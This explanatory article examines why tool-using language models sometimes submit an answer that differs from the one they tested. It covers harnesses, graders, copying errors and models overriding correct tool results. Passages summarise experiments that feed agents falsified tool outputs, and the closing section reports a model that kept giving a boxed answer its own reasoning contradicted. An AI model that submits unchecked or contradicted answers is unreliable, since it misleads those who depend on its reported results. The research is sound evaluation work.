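# When a model's tool check passes but its submitted answer differs from what was checked

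## What does it mean for a submitted answer to differ from the one that was checked?

Developers often connect a language model, a program that generates text, to tools such as a Python interpreter or a command line, and let it work through a task in many steps. With an interpreter, the model can test an answer in code before submitting it. Sometimes the test passes but the model submits a different answer. The run can then score zero even though its log contains a correct answer that passed its test.

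There is no settled name for this event. Here, "mismatch" means that the submitted answer differs from the one the model checked. The term needs a definition because several other failures also produce a score of zero but need different fixes. A model that cannot solve the problem needs better reasoning, while one that solved it but submitted something else may only need a better way to submit its answer.

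A small puzzle makes this concrete. Find five whole numbers, from 0 to at most 12, whose pairwise differences are all distinct. Five numbers form ten pairs, so a correct answer has ten different differences. The list [0,1,4,9,11] works, with differences 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11. (Mathematicians call such a set a Golomb ruler.)

### The path from question to score

Suppose a model receives this puzzle along with a Python tool. The obvious way to find a candidate is to write a short search program. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model only emits a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments, and other software runs it and puts the result into the conversation. In this exchange, known as a tool call, the model only writes and reads text. After the search, the conversation contains the line [0, 1, 4, 9, 11], which the interpreter printed.

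The model then writes a few more lines of Python that compute the list's ten differences and print whether they are all distinct. The interpreter prints "True". This is a local check, a test that the model runs through a tool call before it answers. The checked candidate is the exact list that the code tested.

The harness is the software between the model and its tools. It gives the model its instructions, executes the tool calls, returns the results and collects the answer. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the agent harness, which lets a model act, from the evaluation harness, which hands out tasks, records the steps and adds up the scores. The two can be treated as a single harness when tracing a mismatch. The harness keeps a transcript of every model message, tool call and tool output in a run, in order.

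A harness must detect when the model has finished and identify which of the many numbers in the transcript is its answer, and it often does this by giving the model a special tool for submitting. *ReAct Agent*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes the standard agent in Inspect, the institute's evaluation software. The model keeps using tools until it calls one named submit(), and it gets one attempt unless the developer allows more. *When Tools Lie* (2026) tests mathematical agents with corrupted tool results. Its agents also have computing tools, but they can finish a problem only by calling submit_final_answer.

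In this ordinary design, the model writes the answer again, token by token, with the tool output earlier in the conversation. The software neither copies the checked list into the submission nor requires the two to match. The model usually writes the same list, but copying errors are one source of mismatches.

The harness then has to extract the answer from what the model wrote, and its rule for doing so can be crude. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026), a comparison of methods for solving mathematics problems, uses the contents of the last boxed expression in the response. If there is no box, it uses the text after "the answer is", and if that phrase is missing too, it uses the last number. If a response has neither and ends "so the list is [0,1,4,9,11], and I tested all 10 differences", the rule returns 10 instead of the list.

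By default, Inspect appends the submitted answer to any other text the model wrote alongside the submit call, according to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.agent* documentation. A developer who wants only the answer has to set an option. With the default, a grader that searches the whole text for an expected string could find it in the model's remarks even though the submitted value is wrong. Inspect also drops submit calls from the message history unless the developer keeps them, so anyone looking for a mismatch later should know how these options were set.

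Many harnesses avoid loose text by requiring structured output, an answer in a fixed format. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* describes a feature that ensures a response fits a JSON schema, a formal description of the fields and types the answer must have. This makes the answer easier to read but doesn't check its content. A schema that requires an array of five integers between 0 and 12 accepts both [0,1,4,9,11] and [0,1,4,9,12]. Real Python's reference entry *structured output* says that correctness beyond syntax still needs its own checks.

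The grader, the evaluation's own scoring program or judge, comes last. Some graders compare the answer with a stored key. A key would be awkward for the puzzle because it has several right answers, so a sensible grader computes the differences, much as the local check did. The same code could serve for both, but the model does not control the grader, and the grader scores the submission rather than the candidate in the transcript. *About FrontierMath* describes graders of this kind, which the research organisation Epoch AI uses for a set of unsolved mathematical problems. Each problem comes with a custom program that tests whether a proposed object has the required properties, and Epoch tries these programs out on variants of the problems with known solutions.

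### A definition

Write $c$ for the candidate, $V$ for the local check, $s$ for the text that the model submits, $p$ for the harness's reading rule and $G$ for the grader. The score of the run is $G(p(s))$. A mismatch is a run in which

$$V(c) = \text{pass} \quad\text{and}\quad p(s) \not\sim c,$$

where $\sim$ means "is the same answer under the rules of the task".

Most of the difficulty is in deciding when two answers are equivalent. If the puzzle asks for a set of numbers, [11,9,4,1,0] is the same answer as [0,1,4,9,11]. If it asks for an ascending list, it is a different and probably wrong answer. The mirror image is a subtler case. Subtracting each number of [0,1,4,9,11] from 11 and sorting the results gives [0,2,7,10,11], which has the same differences and is therefore also correct. Mathematicians who catalogue Golomb rulers treat mirror images as one ruler, and a task could adopt that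 convention. But the puzzle as stated asks for five numbers, and this is a different set of five, so the mirror image is a different correct answer. Equivalence can't just mean "equally correct", because then a submission that was never checked but happened to be right would not count as different from the checked answer.

The definition does not use $G$. Whether a run contains a mismatch depends on the transcript and the task's rules for when two answers count as the same, so someone can identify a mismatch without knowing the right answer. $V(c) = \text{pass}$ means that $c$ passed a test the model wrote, and $c$ may still be wrong.

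The definition uses $p(s)$ instead of $s$ because the grader receives only what the harness reads. If a model writes the correct list but the harness reads it as 10, the definition counts a mismatch even though the model's answer was correct. It therefore helps to compare $s$ with $c$ first, and then $p(s)$ with $s$. If the difference first appears in the second comparison, the fault lies in the format or the harness.

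In real transcripts, a model may also test several lists, and three of them may pass. A submission equivalent to any of those three counts as checked, unless a later test rejected it. The submission is therefore a mismatch only if it differs from all three.

Some tasks have no typed answer. In a terminal task, the model works on a computer through shell commands, and the grader inspects the files and settings it leaves behind. Submitting then means little more than stopping. The checked candidate is the set of files as they stood when the test ran, so a mismatch requires a later change. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, formalise this setting in a way close to what is needed here. They find the earliest point in a run at which a complete candidate exists, replay the recorded commands up to that point in a fresh environment, and run the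 official evaluator on the result. For each run, this gives them the correctness of the candidate, the outcome of the agent's own check and the correctness of the final state. But their reference point is the *first* complete candidate, and accuracy rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points between first candidates and final solutions. A difference between those two states is therefore often an improvement. It counts as a mismatch only if the final state differs from every state that a passed check covered.

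### Right and wrong, matched and mismatched

Whether the submission matches the checked candidate and whether it is right are separate questions, and the puzzle can fill all four cells.

| | Submission is right | Submission is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Match** | Check passes on [0,1,4,9,11]; model submits [0,1,4,9,11] | Weak check passes on [0,1,3,6,10]; model submits [0,1,3,6,10] |
| **Mismatch** | Check passes on [0,1,4,9,11]; model submits [0,2,7,10,11] | Check passes on [0,1,4,9,11]; model submits [0,1,4,9,12] |

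The lower right cell shows the case that makes this topic interesting. The last numbers in the two lists differ by 1, which makes the submitted answer wrong because 4 − 1 and 12 − 9 both give 3, and 9 − 1 and 12 − 4 both give 8.

In the upper right cell, the model submitted exactly what it tested, but the test was poor. It checked only whether the gaps between neighbouring numbers were distinct. For [0,1,3,6,10] those gaps are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the test passed even though 3 − 0 equals 6 − 3.

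The lower left cell is easy to overlook because the run earns full marks. The model checked one list and submitted its mirror image, which it had never tested. How often a mismatch still gives a correct answer depends on how many answers similar to the checked one are also correct. In this puzzle, only 22 of the 1,287 ways to choose five numbers from 0 to 12 are correct. There are 40 ways to swap one number in [0,1,4,9,11] for another in the range, and only two of them give a correct answer (replacing the 1 with 3 or with 12). A model that made one of these swaps at random would lose the mark 95% of the time.

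Many tasks have only one right answer, such as a specific integer. For these tasks, the lower left cell can only contain runs where the checked candidate was wrong, the local check passed it, and the model then submitted the correct value anyway. A harness that forced every model to submit its checked candidate would turn those runs from right to wrong. They may be rare, but counting mismatches only among failed runs would miss all of them.

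### Two channels in practice: FrontierMath

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, with 338 in the current version. Its interface separates checking from submitting about as clearly as any real one. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reproduces the prompt, which gives the model two tools. One runs arbitrary Python. The other, submit_answer, takes the code of a Python function named answer(), which has no parameters and returns the answer as an object of a stated type, often an integer. The prompt instructs the model to verify its answer against all the problem's requirements before submitting, and forbids submitting through the Python tool.

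The Python tool is stateless. Each call starts from nothing, so a variable from one call does not exist in the next, and the tool returns only printed output and error messages. A model that has found and tested [0,1,4,9,11] in the interpreter can't then submit "the variable I just checked". It has to write a new piece of code:

`def answer(): return [0, 1, 4, 9, 11]`

In the notation above, $s$ is this code and $p(s)$ is the object it returns when the evaluation software runs it. The model could also put its search program inside the function and let the function find the list again. It then wouldn't have to retype the list, but it would have to retype the program so that it returns its result instead of printing it, has no comments and finishes within 30 seconds. If the retyped program differs from the tested one in some way that matters, the returned value may differ too. The interface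 therefore allows mismatches in either a typed value or code, and those in code are harder to see because a reader has to run the function to know what the model submitted.

A run has a hard limit of 1,000,000 tokens, and a model that reaches 660,000 must use submit_answer in its next message. Epoch says this rule is meant to give the model its best chance of submitting something before the hard limit ends the conversation. But the model can reach 660,000 tokens in the middle of its work, when its latest idea is untested and the last candidate it tested has begun to look doubtful.

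None of this shows that mismatches are common on FrontierMath. The prompt includes an instruction to verify the answer, but the model itself has to make sure it submits the answer it verified. Epoch recommends reading its logs of the public questions to understand the set-up, and outsiders could also check those logs for mismatches.

### Other failures with the same score

The simplest alternative is that the model never ran a check. Then there is no $c$ with $V(c) = \text{pass}$, so the submission has nothing to differ from. This seems to be unusual in terminal work. Luo and colleagues tested ten agents on TerminalBench 2.1 and found some attempt at verification in 99.53% of the runs that reached a complete candidate. All ten agents ran in the same harness, so the figure may partly reflect the harness's design, and it may not hold for mathematics problems or short questions.

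A weak check, one that a wrong answer can also pass, is a much more serious rival explanation. In the same experiments, only 51.52% of the candidates that passed their check without an error were correct. The transcript of such a run shows a passed check and a matching submission, but the grade is zero. Comparing the submission with the candidate rules out a mismatch and shows that the check was at fault, as with [0,1,3,6,10].

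The grader can also be wrong, even in well-known evaluations. When Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a researcher at Anthropic found that the grading penalised "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". The researcher also found other problems, including ambiguous instructions and tasks that no one could reproduce exactly. After corrections and a switch to a less restrictive harness, the score was 95%. Because several things changed together, it is unknown how much of the increase came from fixing the rounding fault.

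Epoch AI has published similar corrections. According to the January 2026 entry in the changelog of its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a faulty grader for one problem had affected earlier scores. Regrading the stored solutions gave credit to GPT-5 Pro and to four versions or settings of GPT-5.2, whose correct answers had been marked wrong. One of the public problems was misstated, and several models had correctly answered it as written. In June 2026, Epoch released a second version of the whole benchmark, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Some submissions marked wrong in older FrontierMath logs are therefore probably right.

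The reading rule $p$, which extracts the answer from the model's output for the grader, can cause more errors than either the model or the grader. Zheng and Hsu (2026), in *Grading the Grader*, had a data-analysis system answer 153 numerical questions and read every transcript by hand. The system had answered 72 correctly. An automatic grader that took the last number in the output as the answer recognised 19 of those. The same grader recognised 62 when it used a parser that looked for the passage most relevant to the question, and a language model reading the full output recognised 70. Most of the apparent failures among the 72 correct answers therefore came from a poor reading rule. Zheng and Hsu also mention a scorer that treats "0.2" and "0.20" as different answers. If the task asks for a value, those strings are equivalent, so checking one and submitting the other is not a mismatch,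 even if the scorer marks it as one.

These faults can occur together in one run. A wrong list can pass a weak check, the model can then miscopy it into another wrong list, and the grader may be one that would have rejected even the right list. In that case, copying the checked list correctly would not have changed the result. We can therefore blame a failure on the mismatch only if we know that the grader would have accepted the checked answer.

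Recent work on agents draws a related line between finding an answer and submitting it. Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, consider a run in which a correct proof already sits in memory while the controlling model submits a flawed revision. The final score can't distinguish that run from one that never produced a correct proof. They split the probability of success into two factors:

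$$\Pr(\text{correct submission}) = \Pr(\text{a correct answer exists in the run}) \times \Pr(\text{correct submission} \mid \text{one exists}).$$

They call the first factor coverage and the second selection. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) divides the path into three steps: computing the right value, seeing it, and answering with it.

Selection failures and mismatches overlap but are not the same. Selection depends on which answers were correct, not on whether the model tested them, so measuring it requires grading the intermediate work. If the flawed revision had passed a sloppy test of its own before the model submitted it, the submission would be a selection failure but, by the definition above, a match. Submitting the mirror-image list [0,2,7,10,11] was a successful selection but a mismatch, because the model never checked that list.

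## Why do models make mistakes when copying a checked answer?

A language model has to retype a list token by token, whereas a program copies the stored data exactly, however long the list is. Tokens are short pieces of text, such as a word fragment, a few digits or a comma. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one and adds it to the text the model reads for the next step. Having the interpreter's output earlier in that text makes the right token very likely but not certain.

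Ordinary models have to learn copying from data, and they can learn it imperfectly, but engineers can build in something closer to a real copy operation. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, gave small models a second output component that points at an earlier position in the text and reproduces the token there. They tested whether the models could retrieve a seven-digit number hidden in filler text, much of it longer than anything the models had trained on. The component raised the average score only from 49.7% to 54.8% in models that attend to the whole text, but from 14.3% to 99.4% in models whose ordinary attention covers just the last 256 tokens. Finding a hidden number is harder, though, than copying a list that the interpreter has just printed.

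### How a model keeps its place

Suppose the model has written "[0, 1, 4," and needs the next number. It could count the three numbers it has written and take the fourth from the source. Or it could find where "1, 4," appears earlier in the text and copy the number after it, 9. *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes this matching as the usual way that transformers, the architecture behind most language models, copy text. Researchers call the parts of the network that do this matching induction heads.

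Matching the last few items written against the source works as long as they occur there only once. In the list 7, 3, 7, 3, 7, 3, 8, the pair "7, 3" occurs three times, followed twice by 7 and once by 8. After writing "7, 3", the model has to choose between 7 and 8. The right choice depends on how many pairs it has already written, and the nearby numbers are not enough to determine that.

Counting is awkward for a transformer, and *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why. The usual ways of encoding position make it easy to look back a fixed distance, but when a model copies a list of $n$ tokens, the token it needs is roughly $n$ places back, so the distance changes with the length of the list. Wen and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer with such an encoding can't copy every string of zeros and ones, even when the strings have at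 most five symbols. Two layers are enough in principle, so larger models could learn to copy by position. In a small model they trained, some attention went to the markers around the string, which helps with counting, and some went to matching content. In a failed example, the last layer also attended at regular intervals to wrong tokens near the right one.

Wen and colleagues also tested five commercial models in June 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. One task was to turn 200 to 500 comma-separated measurements into a Python list, which is very close to what a model does when it copies tool output into a submission. All five models failed on a substantial share of the lists, and their accuracy fell as the lists got longer. But the researchers deliberately chose hard cases, using measurements from signals that repeat every 2 to 10 values because they expected repetition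 to cause errors. They also ran some of the models with reasoning off or set low.

A transcript can create the same ambiguity even when the answer itself contains no repetition. If the model tested and rejected [0,1,4,9,12] before it found [0,1,4,9,11], then "1,4,9," appears in two places with different continuations. When copying the correct list, the model could plausibly follow the wrong continuation and submit the list it had rejected. This is a guess, because neither Wen and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues tested that arrangement.

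### Long lists of numbers

*Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (Haque, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of copying into code. The prompts contained 100, 300 or 500 decimals, such as 56745205.12641613782888039275, and asked for Python code that included every one. In one version, the model had to declare a variable for each number. In the other, it also had to add the numbers up and could not use a list. Haque and colleagues ran eleven open-weight models, with 3 billion to 236 billion parameters, 1,100 times for each version at each length. The table gives results for the five models that ever copied all 100 numbers.

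| Model | Runs with all 100 numbers | Average share copied: 100 numbers | 300 numbers | 500 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120B | 100% | 100% | 73.9% | 35.9% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 99.0% | 99.9% | 52.9% | 25.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 94.5% | 99.7% | 11.3% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 94.5% | 97.4% | 3.7% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.5% | 99.7% | 23.2% | 1.5% |
| All eleven models | 41.3% | 63.5% | 15.7% | 7.1% |

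When copying 300 or 500 numbers, no model included all of them in any run. The best run at 500 included 271. Model size was a poor predictor of accuracy, since the smallest model usually copied 100 numbers perfectly and the largest never did.

In 45% of the runs with 300 numbers and 57% of those with 500, the output contained none of the expected numbers. These can't all be ordinary copying slips. The 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss model returned none of the expected numbers in 25% of its runs with 300 numbers but in only 6.5% of its runs with 500. If the cause were slips that become more common on longer lists, the rate would be higher with 500. A refusal, a placeholder or a length limit in the serving software could each produce such a run. A length limit is a serious possibility for the partial copies too, because even at three digits per token, the digits of 500 such numbers fill 5,000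 tokens in the prompt and another 5,000 in the reply. Haque and colleagues did not analyse the raw outputs, and they say they can't prove or exclude truncation.

Their scoring rule counts a number as copied if its exact string occurs anywhere in the output. A number that the model rounded or wrote in scientific notation counts as lost, even if the task would accept it. But the rule ignores order, duplicates and extra wrong values, so a "perfect" run could still contain a wrong list. To find mismatches in the sense defined earlier, someone would have to run or parse the code and compare the values.

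The numbers in this experiment came from the prompt, and no model tested anything before answering. The experiment therefore measures only one component of a mismatch, in models weaker than the best current ones. The collapse at 300 numbers is not an estimate of how often a modern agent miscopies its own tool output.

Stronger models also seem to make a different kind of error. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) measured the damage that accumulates when a model edits a document repeatedly. Deleted content explained 70–73% of the damage by GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22–27% of the damage by Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet, where most of the damage was altered content. Editing is a looser task than copying, but the type of error matters for detection because counting the items in a list reveals a missing number but not a changed one.

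### Strings that repeat

The best models copy random text much better than you might expect from the table above. Guo and colleagues asked Qwen3.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 to copy strings of 30 to 3,000 lowercase letters, with 50 trials for each length and type of string. The models copied random strings almost flawlessly, but often failed when the string consisted of long runs of the same letter, or of one letter throughout. Quotation marks, spaces and extra lines didn't count as errors, so formatting doesn't explain the difference.

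Qwen3.5 failed in at least three ways on strings of 300 identical letters. Given 300 b's, it kept writing b's well past the end. Given 300 i's, it stopped too early. For a third string, it returned nothing. Its replies were empty in 69 of 250 trials with a single repeated letter and 43 of 250 trials with long runs, but in none of 250 trials with random strings of the same lengths.

The failure to stop is fairly clearly due to repetition in the text. One common tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, turns 300 b's into 75 copies of the token "bbbb", which the model has to write out before ending its answer. The text just before the current position looks the same after 40 copies as after 75, so the model can't use matching to find where to stop.

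Guo and colleagues prove a version of this for transformers in which position enters only as an adjustment to attention, and the adjustment stops changing beyond some distance. The proof relies on rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so if a program keeps adding the same small amount to a running total, the stored total eventually stops changing. With $p$-bit numbers, this happens after at most $2^p$ additions. Once every layer has reached that point, another "b" doesn't change the model's prediction. So if the model correctly predicted the last "b", it must then predict another, and it keeps going until it runs out of room.

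This proof does not cover rotary position encoding, which most leading models use, or explain why a model would stop early or return nothing. But Guo and colleagues trained small models with rotary encoding, and these had the same weakness. When the strings were close to the longest in their training, the models copied 97% of random strings but 26% of strings of one repeated letter, though results varied widely between training runs.

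Better position information fixed the problem in a two-layer model. Guo and colleagues let the model track each token's distance from a marker using the remainders after dividing that distance by 5, 7, 11 and 13. Together, the four remainders identify any distance below 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005. After training on strings of up to 2,000 letters, the model copied all three types almost perfectly up to length 5,000. At length 5,008, its accuracy on random strings was 0.35%. A failure so close to the predicted limit is good evidence that the model was copying by position.

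### The odds of a perfect copy

Small error rates matter because one wrong item can spoil the whole answer. If a model copies each item correctly with probability $q$, and errors are independent, it copies all $N$ items correctly with probability

$$P(\text{perfect copy}) = q^N.$$

At $q = 0.999$, the chance of copying every item correctly is 0.905 for 100 items, 0.741 for 300 and 0.606 for 500. The model would therefore make at least one error in about two in five lists of 500 items. To copy a list of that length perfectly 99% of the time, it would need an accuracy of 99.998% per item, or about one error in 50,000 items.

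Real errors are not independent, so the formula can predict too many or too few perfect copies, as the results of Haque and colleagues show. Llama 3.3 70B correctly copied 99.67% of the numbers in lists of 100. At that rate, the formula predicts perfect copies in 72% of runs, close to the observed 66.5%. DeepSeek-R1 70B correctly copied 97.38%, for which the formula predicts only 7%, but 94.5% of its runs were perfect because its errors were concentrated in a few very bad runs.

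The formula overestimates how often models copy longer lists perfectly. The 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss model copied every number correctly in roughly 200 runs of 100 numbers each. An error rate above about 1.5 in 10,000 would probably have produced at least one mistake in those 20,000 numbers. At that rate, about 95% of the copies of 300 numbers should have been perfect, but none were. Either the error rate rose steeply with length or something else, such as an output limit, interfered.

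Independent evidence suggests that error rates rise over a long output. *LongProc* (2025), a benchmark of long structured outputs, found that accuracy generally fell faster with length than a constant error rate per entry would predict. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running sum over many turns, with all the values they needed in the prompt. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. It fell further when the researchers planted wrong answers in earlier turns, so the models' own mistakes made new ones more likely. Planted errors did not have this effect on models that reasoned before answering, which is one reason to expect current agents to compound their mistakes less often.

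An error can also persist without causing new ones. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with reasoning off, process a series of records and add one to a counter each time. The counter was never wrong in 8,000 undisturbed steps. Serval then raised the counter in one of the model's earlier replies by 10, and the model kept counting from the wrong value in all 20 runs. When a reminder of the true value came before each message, the model corrected the counter within two steps. Something similar could happen in copying. If a model skips from row 12 of a table to row 14, the row it has just written still matches the source, so it continues with row 15 and leaves row 13 out.

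*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that long outputs are safer than $q^N$ implies, because errors gather at a few key tokens while context makes the others nearly certain. In copying, the key tokens would presumably be those where several places in the source match. That would fit the contrast between random and repeated strings. It would also mean that a single accuracy figure such as 99.9% is a poor guide to how well a model will copy a particular list, because the content matters as much as the length.

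### Errors in copying the input

Models also copy data before they check anything, when they type the facts of a problem into a program. Liu (2026) studied this in *Seeing vs. Counting*, using drawings of grids in which lines join some neighbouring points. The questions asked for counts, such as the number of ways to connect all the points without forming a loop. On the largest grids, from 7 × 7 to 10 × 10 points, Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote programs that solved 57 of 60 questions when it received the lines as exact text. When it had to read the lines from the image, it solved at most 14 of 60 with a single call.

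The programs' logic was mostly sound. Liu examined 101 wrong programs from grids of all sizes and found that 53 had copied the graph incorrectly but computed the right answer for that copy. Only 9 had the right graph and computed a wrong answer, while 13 had both faults and 26 contained no list of lines. On the largest grids, all 28 wrong programs contained a wrong graph, and 22 of them solved that graph exactly.

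A local check of such a program would normally pass, since the program processes the data it has correctly. The model would then submit the number it had checked, so there would be no mismatch by the earlier definition. It is still the same kind of fault, because data changed while the model was moving it from one place to another and the code that followed gave no warning.

Reading an image differs from copying text, though. When reading whole images, the model missed 38 of 1,384 horizontal lines but only 6 of 1,393 vertical ones. It also tended to miss the same lines when it reread an image, so repeating a transcription in the same way is a weak check on it. Liu combined two readings and settled disagreements with close-up crops. Two upright readings gave an exact transcription for 57 of 96 new grids, while one upright and one rotated reading gave 86.

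### Which answers are at risk

Copying errors are most likely in long lists and large grids. A 30 × 30 grid has 900 cells, and at 99.9% accuracy per cell, with independent errors, a model would copy it perfectly only 41% of the time. Rows in a grid also often resemble each other, so the model can continue from the wrong row. Strings with long runs of one symbol are error-prone even at moderate lengths, mainly because the model can end the run too early or too late.

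A hash is a long string of characters that identifies a file or a message. A typical one has 64 characters, and a single wrong character makes it useless. But hashes look random, and the results for random strings suggest that a leading model will almost always copy one correctly. A file with several hundred hashes is riskier to copy, as other long lists are.

A model may also try to improve text that it has to copy word for word. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (2026), models had to reproduce a doctor's note inside a JSON field, and some of them frequently summarised or edited it. The paper suggests having a program insert the note instead, which is a form of submission by reference.

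Models rarely make mistakes when copying a single integer, a name, a yes-or-no answer or a multiple-choice letter. Even with the five-number list from the puzzle, a model that copies each number with 99.9% accuracy would get the whole list right 99.5% of the time, and the real figure is probably higher. So if a model checks one short integer and submits a different one, it is more likely that it changed its answer or was answer thrashing (swinging back and forth between two answers) than that it made a copying mistake.

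## Why would a model submit something other than the result it obtained?

When a model's code has returned 17 and the model submits 18, a copying slip is possible but unlikely. More plausibly, the model had reached 18 by its own reasoning and kept it. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, give this example. The question asks for the squared distance from the origin to the nearest point on the curve $y = \tfrac{1}{2}x^2 - 9$. With $u = x^2$, the squared distance is

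$$u + \left(\tfrac{u}{2} - 9\right)^2 = \tfrac{u^2}{4} - 8u + 81,$$

which is smallest at $u = 16$, where it equals 17. The code got this right. The model's written reasoning gave 18, which happens to be the squared distance to the points where the curve crosses the horizontal axis, and the model submitted 18.

### When the reasoning and the code disagree

Xu and colleagues studied open-weight models that had learned, through reinforcement learning, to run Python while solving mathematics problems. They gave a language-model judge more than 32,000 solutions, along with the standard answers. The judge looked for contradictions between the model's reasoning and the output of its code, and recorded which one the model had followed. Between 40% and 60% of the wrong solutions contained a contradiction. In more than half of the contradictions, the model followed its reasoning rather than the code's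 output.

They call a wrong answer given despite a correct tool result "Tool Ignored", and such answers made up at least 15% of errors for every model and dataset they examined. But for that count, the judge was told to check only whether the code returned a correct result. So a model that accepted the result and then miscopied it, or wrote it in a format the grader rejected, would count as having ignored the tool.

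Neither figure measures how often a model submits an answer that differs from the one it checked, because the code may compute an answer without testing it, and the contradiction may concern an intermediate value. The prompt for one family of models in the study, SimpleTIR, also gave them some encouragement to overrule the code. It describes the code's result as only auxiliary and adds, "you can choose to believe or not believe it."

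The remedy that Xu and colleagues propose works while the model is running and needs no retraining. When the model calls the tool, their software pauses it and computes a confidence score for the code it has just written:

$$C = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} m_i\right)^{1/n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the code and $m_i$ is the highest probability the model gave to any token at position $i$. If $C$ is at least 0.96, the software inserts a sentence, phrased as the model's own thought, saying that the model should believe the result. If $C$ is lower, it inserts a sentence suggesting improving the code or rethinking the reasoning.

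Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points across eight models. The 32-billion-parameter ReTool model gained the most, rising from 61.7% to 69.2%. Some of these averages depend heavily on one benchmark. About two thirds of the total gain for the 7-billion-parameter SimpleTIR model came from Minerva, where its score rose from 30.1% to 46.7%. All the models had 32 billion parameters or fewer, so the result may not apply to current frontier models, which probably handle such conflicts differently.

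Xu and colleagues also tried other thresholds. When they set the threshold so low that the models always accepted the code's result, accuracy fell significantly. So the models had been right, at least sometimes, to reject the code's result.

### When departing from the tool is right

How much weight the code deserves depends on how reliable it is compared with the reasoning. Suppose the reasoning is right with probability $r$ and the code with probability $t$, and their errors are independent. If they disagree and exactly one of them is right, the probability that it is the code is

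$$\frac{t(1-r)}{t(1-r) + r(1-t)}.$$

With $t = 0.95$ and $r = 0.8$, this is 83%, and the model should normally follow the code. With $t = 0.7$ and $r = 0.9$, it is only 21%. The second case isn't far-fetched, because the model writes the code itself and can easily program the wrong problem. (Independence is a generous assumption for the same reason: a model that misreads the question will often misread it in both places.)

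In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) set up conflicts in which the tool was always wrong. In one experiment, 14 models had to evaluate 300 arithmetic expressions with a code executor. After each successful execution, the researchers' software falsified every number in the output by multiplying or dividing it by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign in half the problems. On average, the models submitted the false value in 35.5% of runs. On problems that a model could solve without the tool, the rate was still 33.5%, ranging from 4.7% for Muse Glimmer-30B to 60.2% for GPT-5.4-nano.

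In this experiment, a run could be correct only if its answer differed from the tool's output. A program that searched the logs for such differences would therefore have flagged every correct run.

Xu's models usually kept their own reasoning and Yang's often gave theirs up, but the results are closer when both sets of models use code. Xu and colleagues studied only mathematics with code, where a model can often work out the answer itself. Yang's models avoided the false value in nearly two thirds of runs with the code executor. With web search, however, they adopted a plausible false answer 68.0% of the time, and 56.4% of the time on questions they could answer unaided.

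Stronger models have the same weakness in web search. Yang and colleagues gave a subset of the questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, and all four adopted the false answer about half the time. Prompting models to verify tool results made them adopt false answers less often with all three kinds of tool in the study (the third was another model that summarised documents). Their accuracy with tools that gave no false results stayed about the same.

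*ToolGate* (2026) found a lower rate of harm in an experiment where agents could call tools while answering questions about images. When the agent's answer was right before the call and the tool's output was wrong, the agent's answer after the call was wrong in 43 of 309 cases (13.9%). *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025) concludes, much like the formula above, that most of the harm from tool evidence occurs when the model's own answer was already better supported than the tool's output was likely to be.

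Models can also recover from bad evidence, often without mentioning it. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* starts with successful runs on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. The researchers replaced one tool output that the answer depended on, then let the model continue with uncorrupted tools. They did this 3,175 times, using three models and six kinds of corruption. In 87.5% of the runs they judged, the model still reached the correct answer. In 54.8%, it did so without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. If both percentages refer to the same set of runs, the model left the bad evidence unacknowledged in about 63% of its recoveries.

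These conditions made recovery easier because the model had already solved each question once and could find the true facts again with its next search. Models often noticed when evidence was missing or plainly irrelevant, but they usually missed false evidence that was fluently written. Recovery also varied a lot by model. Depending on the conditions, GPT-4.1 recovered in 94–98% of cases and Llama 3.3 70B in 71–78%.

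A mismatch therefore doesn't show that the model made an error, and how worrying it is depends on how reliable the check is. In the terminal tasks that Luo and colleagues studied, barely half of the candidates that passed were correct, so a model could have had good reason to abandon one. In the number puzzle, a model that sees the full check pass on [0,1,4,9,11] has almost no reason to think the list is wrong.

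### Answer thrashing

In answer thrashing, a model keeps writing an answer that contradicts its reasoning, whereas in an ordinary disagreement it submits the answer that its reasoning supports. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reproduces an example from training. The model is working out the area $S$ of a triangle and reaches $-\tfrac{1}{2}S = -12$, so $S = 24$, but then writes 48. It notices the mistake and repeatedly tries to correct it, but writes 48 each time, at one point blaming a demon. Its final solution correctly derives 24 again but gives 48 as the boxed answer.

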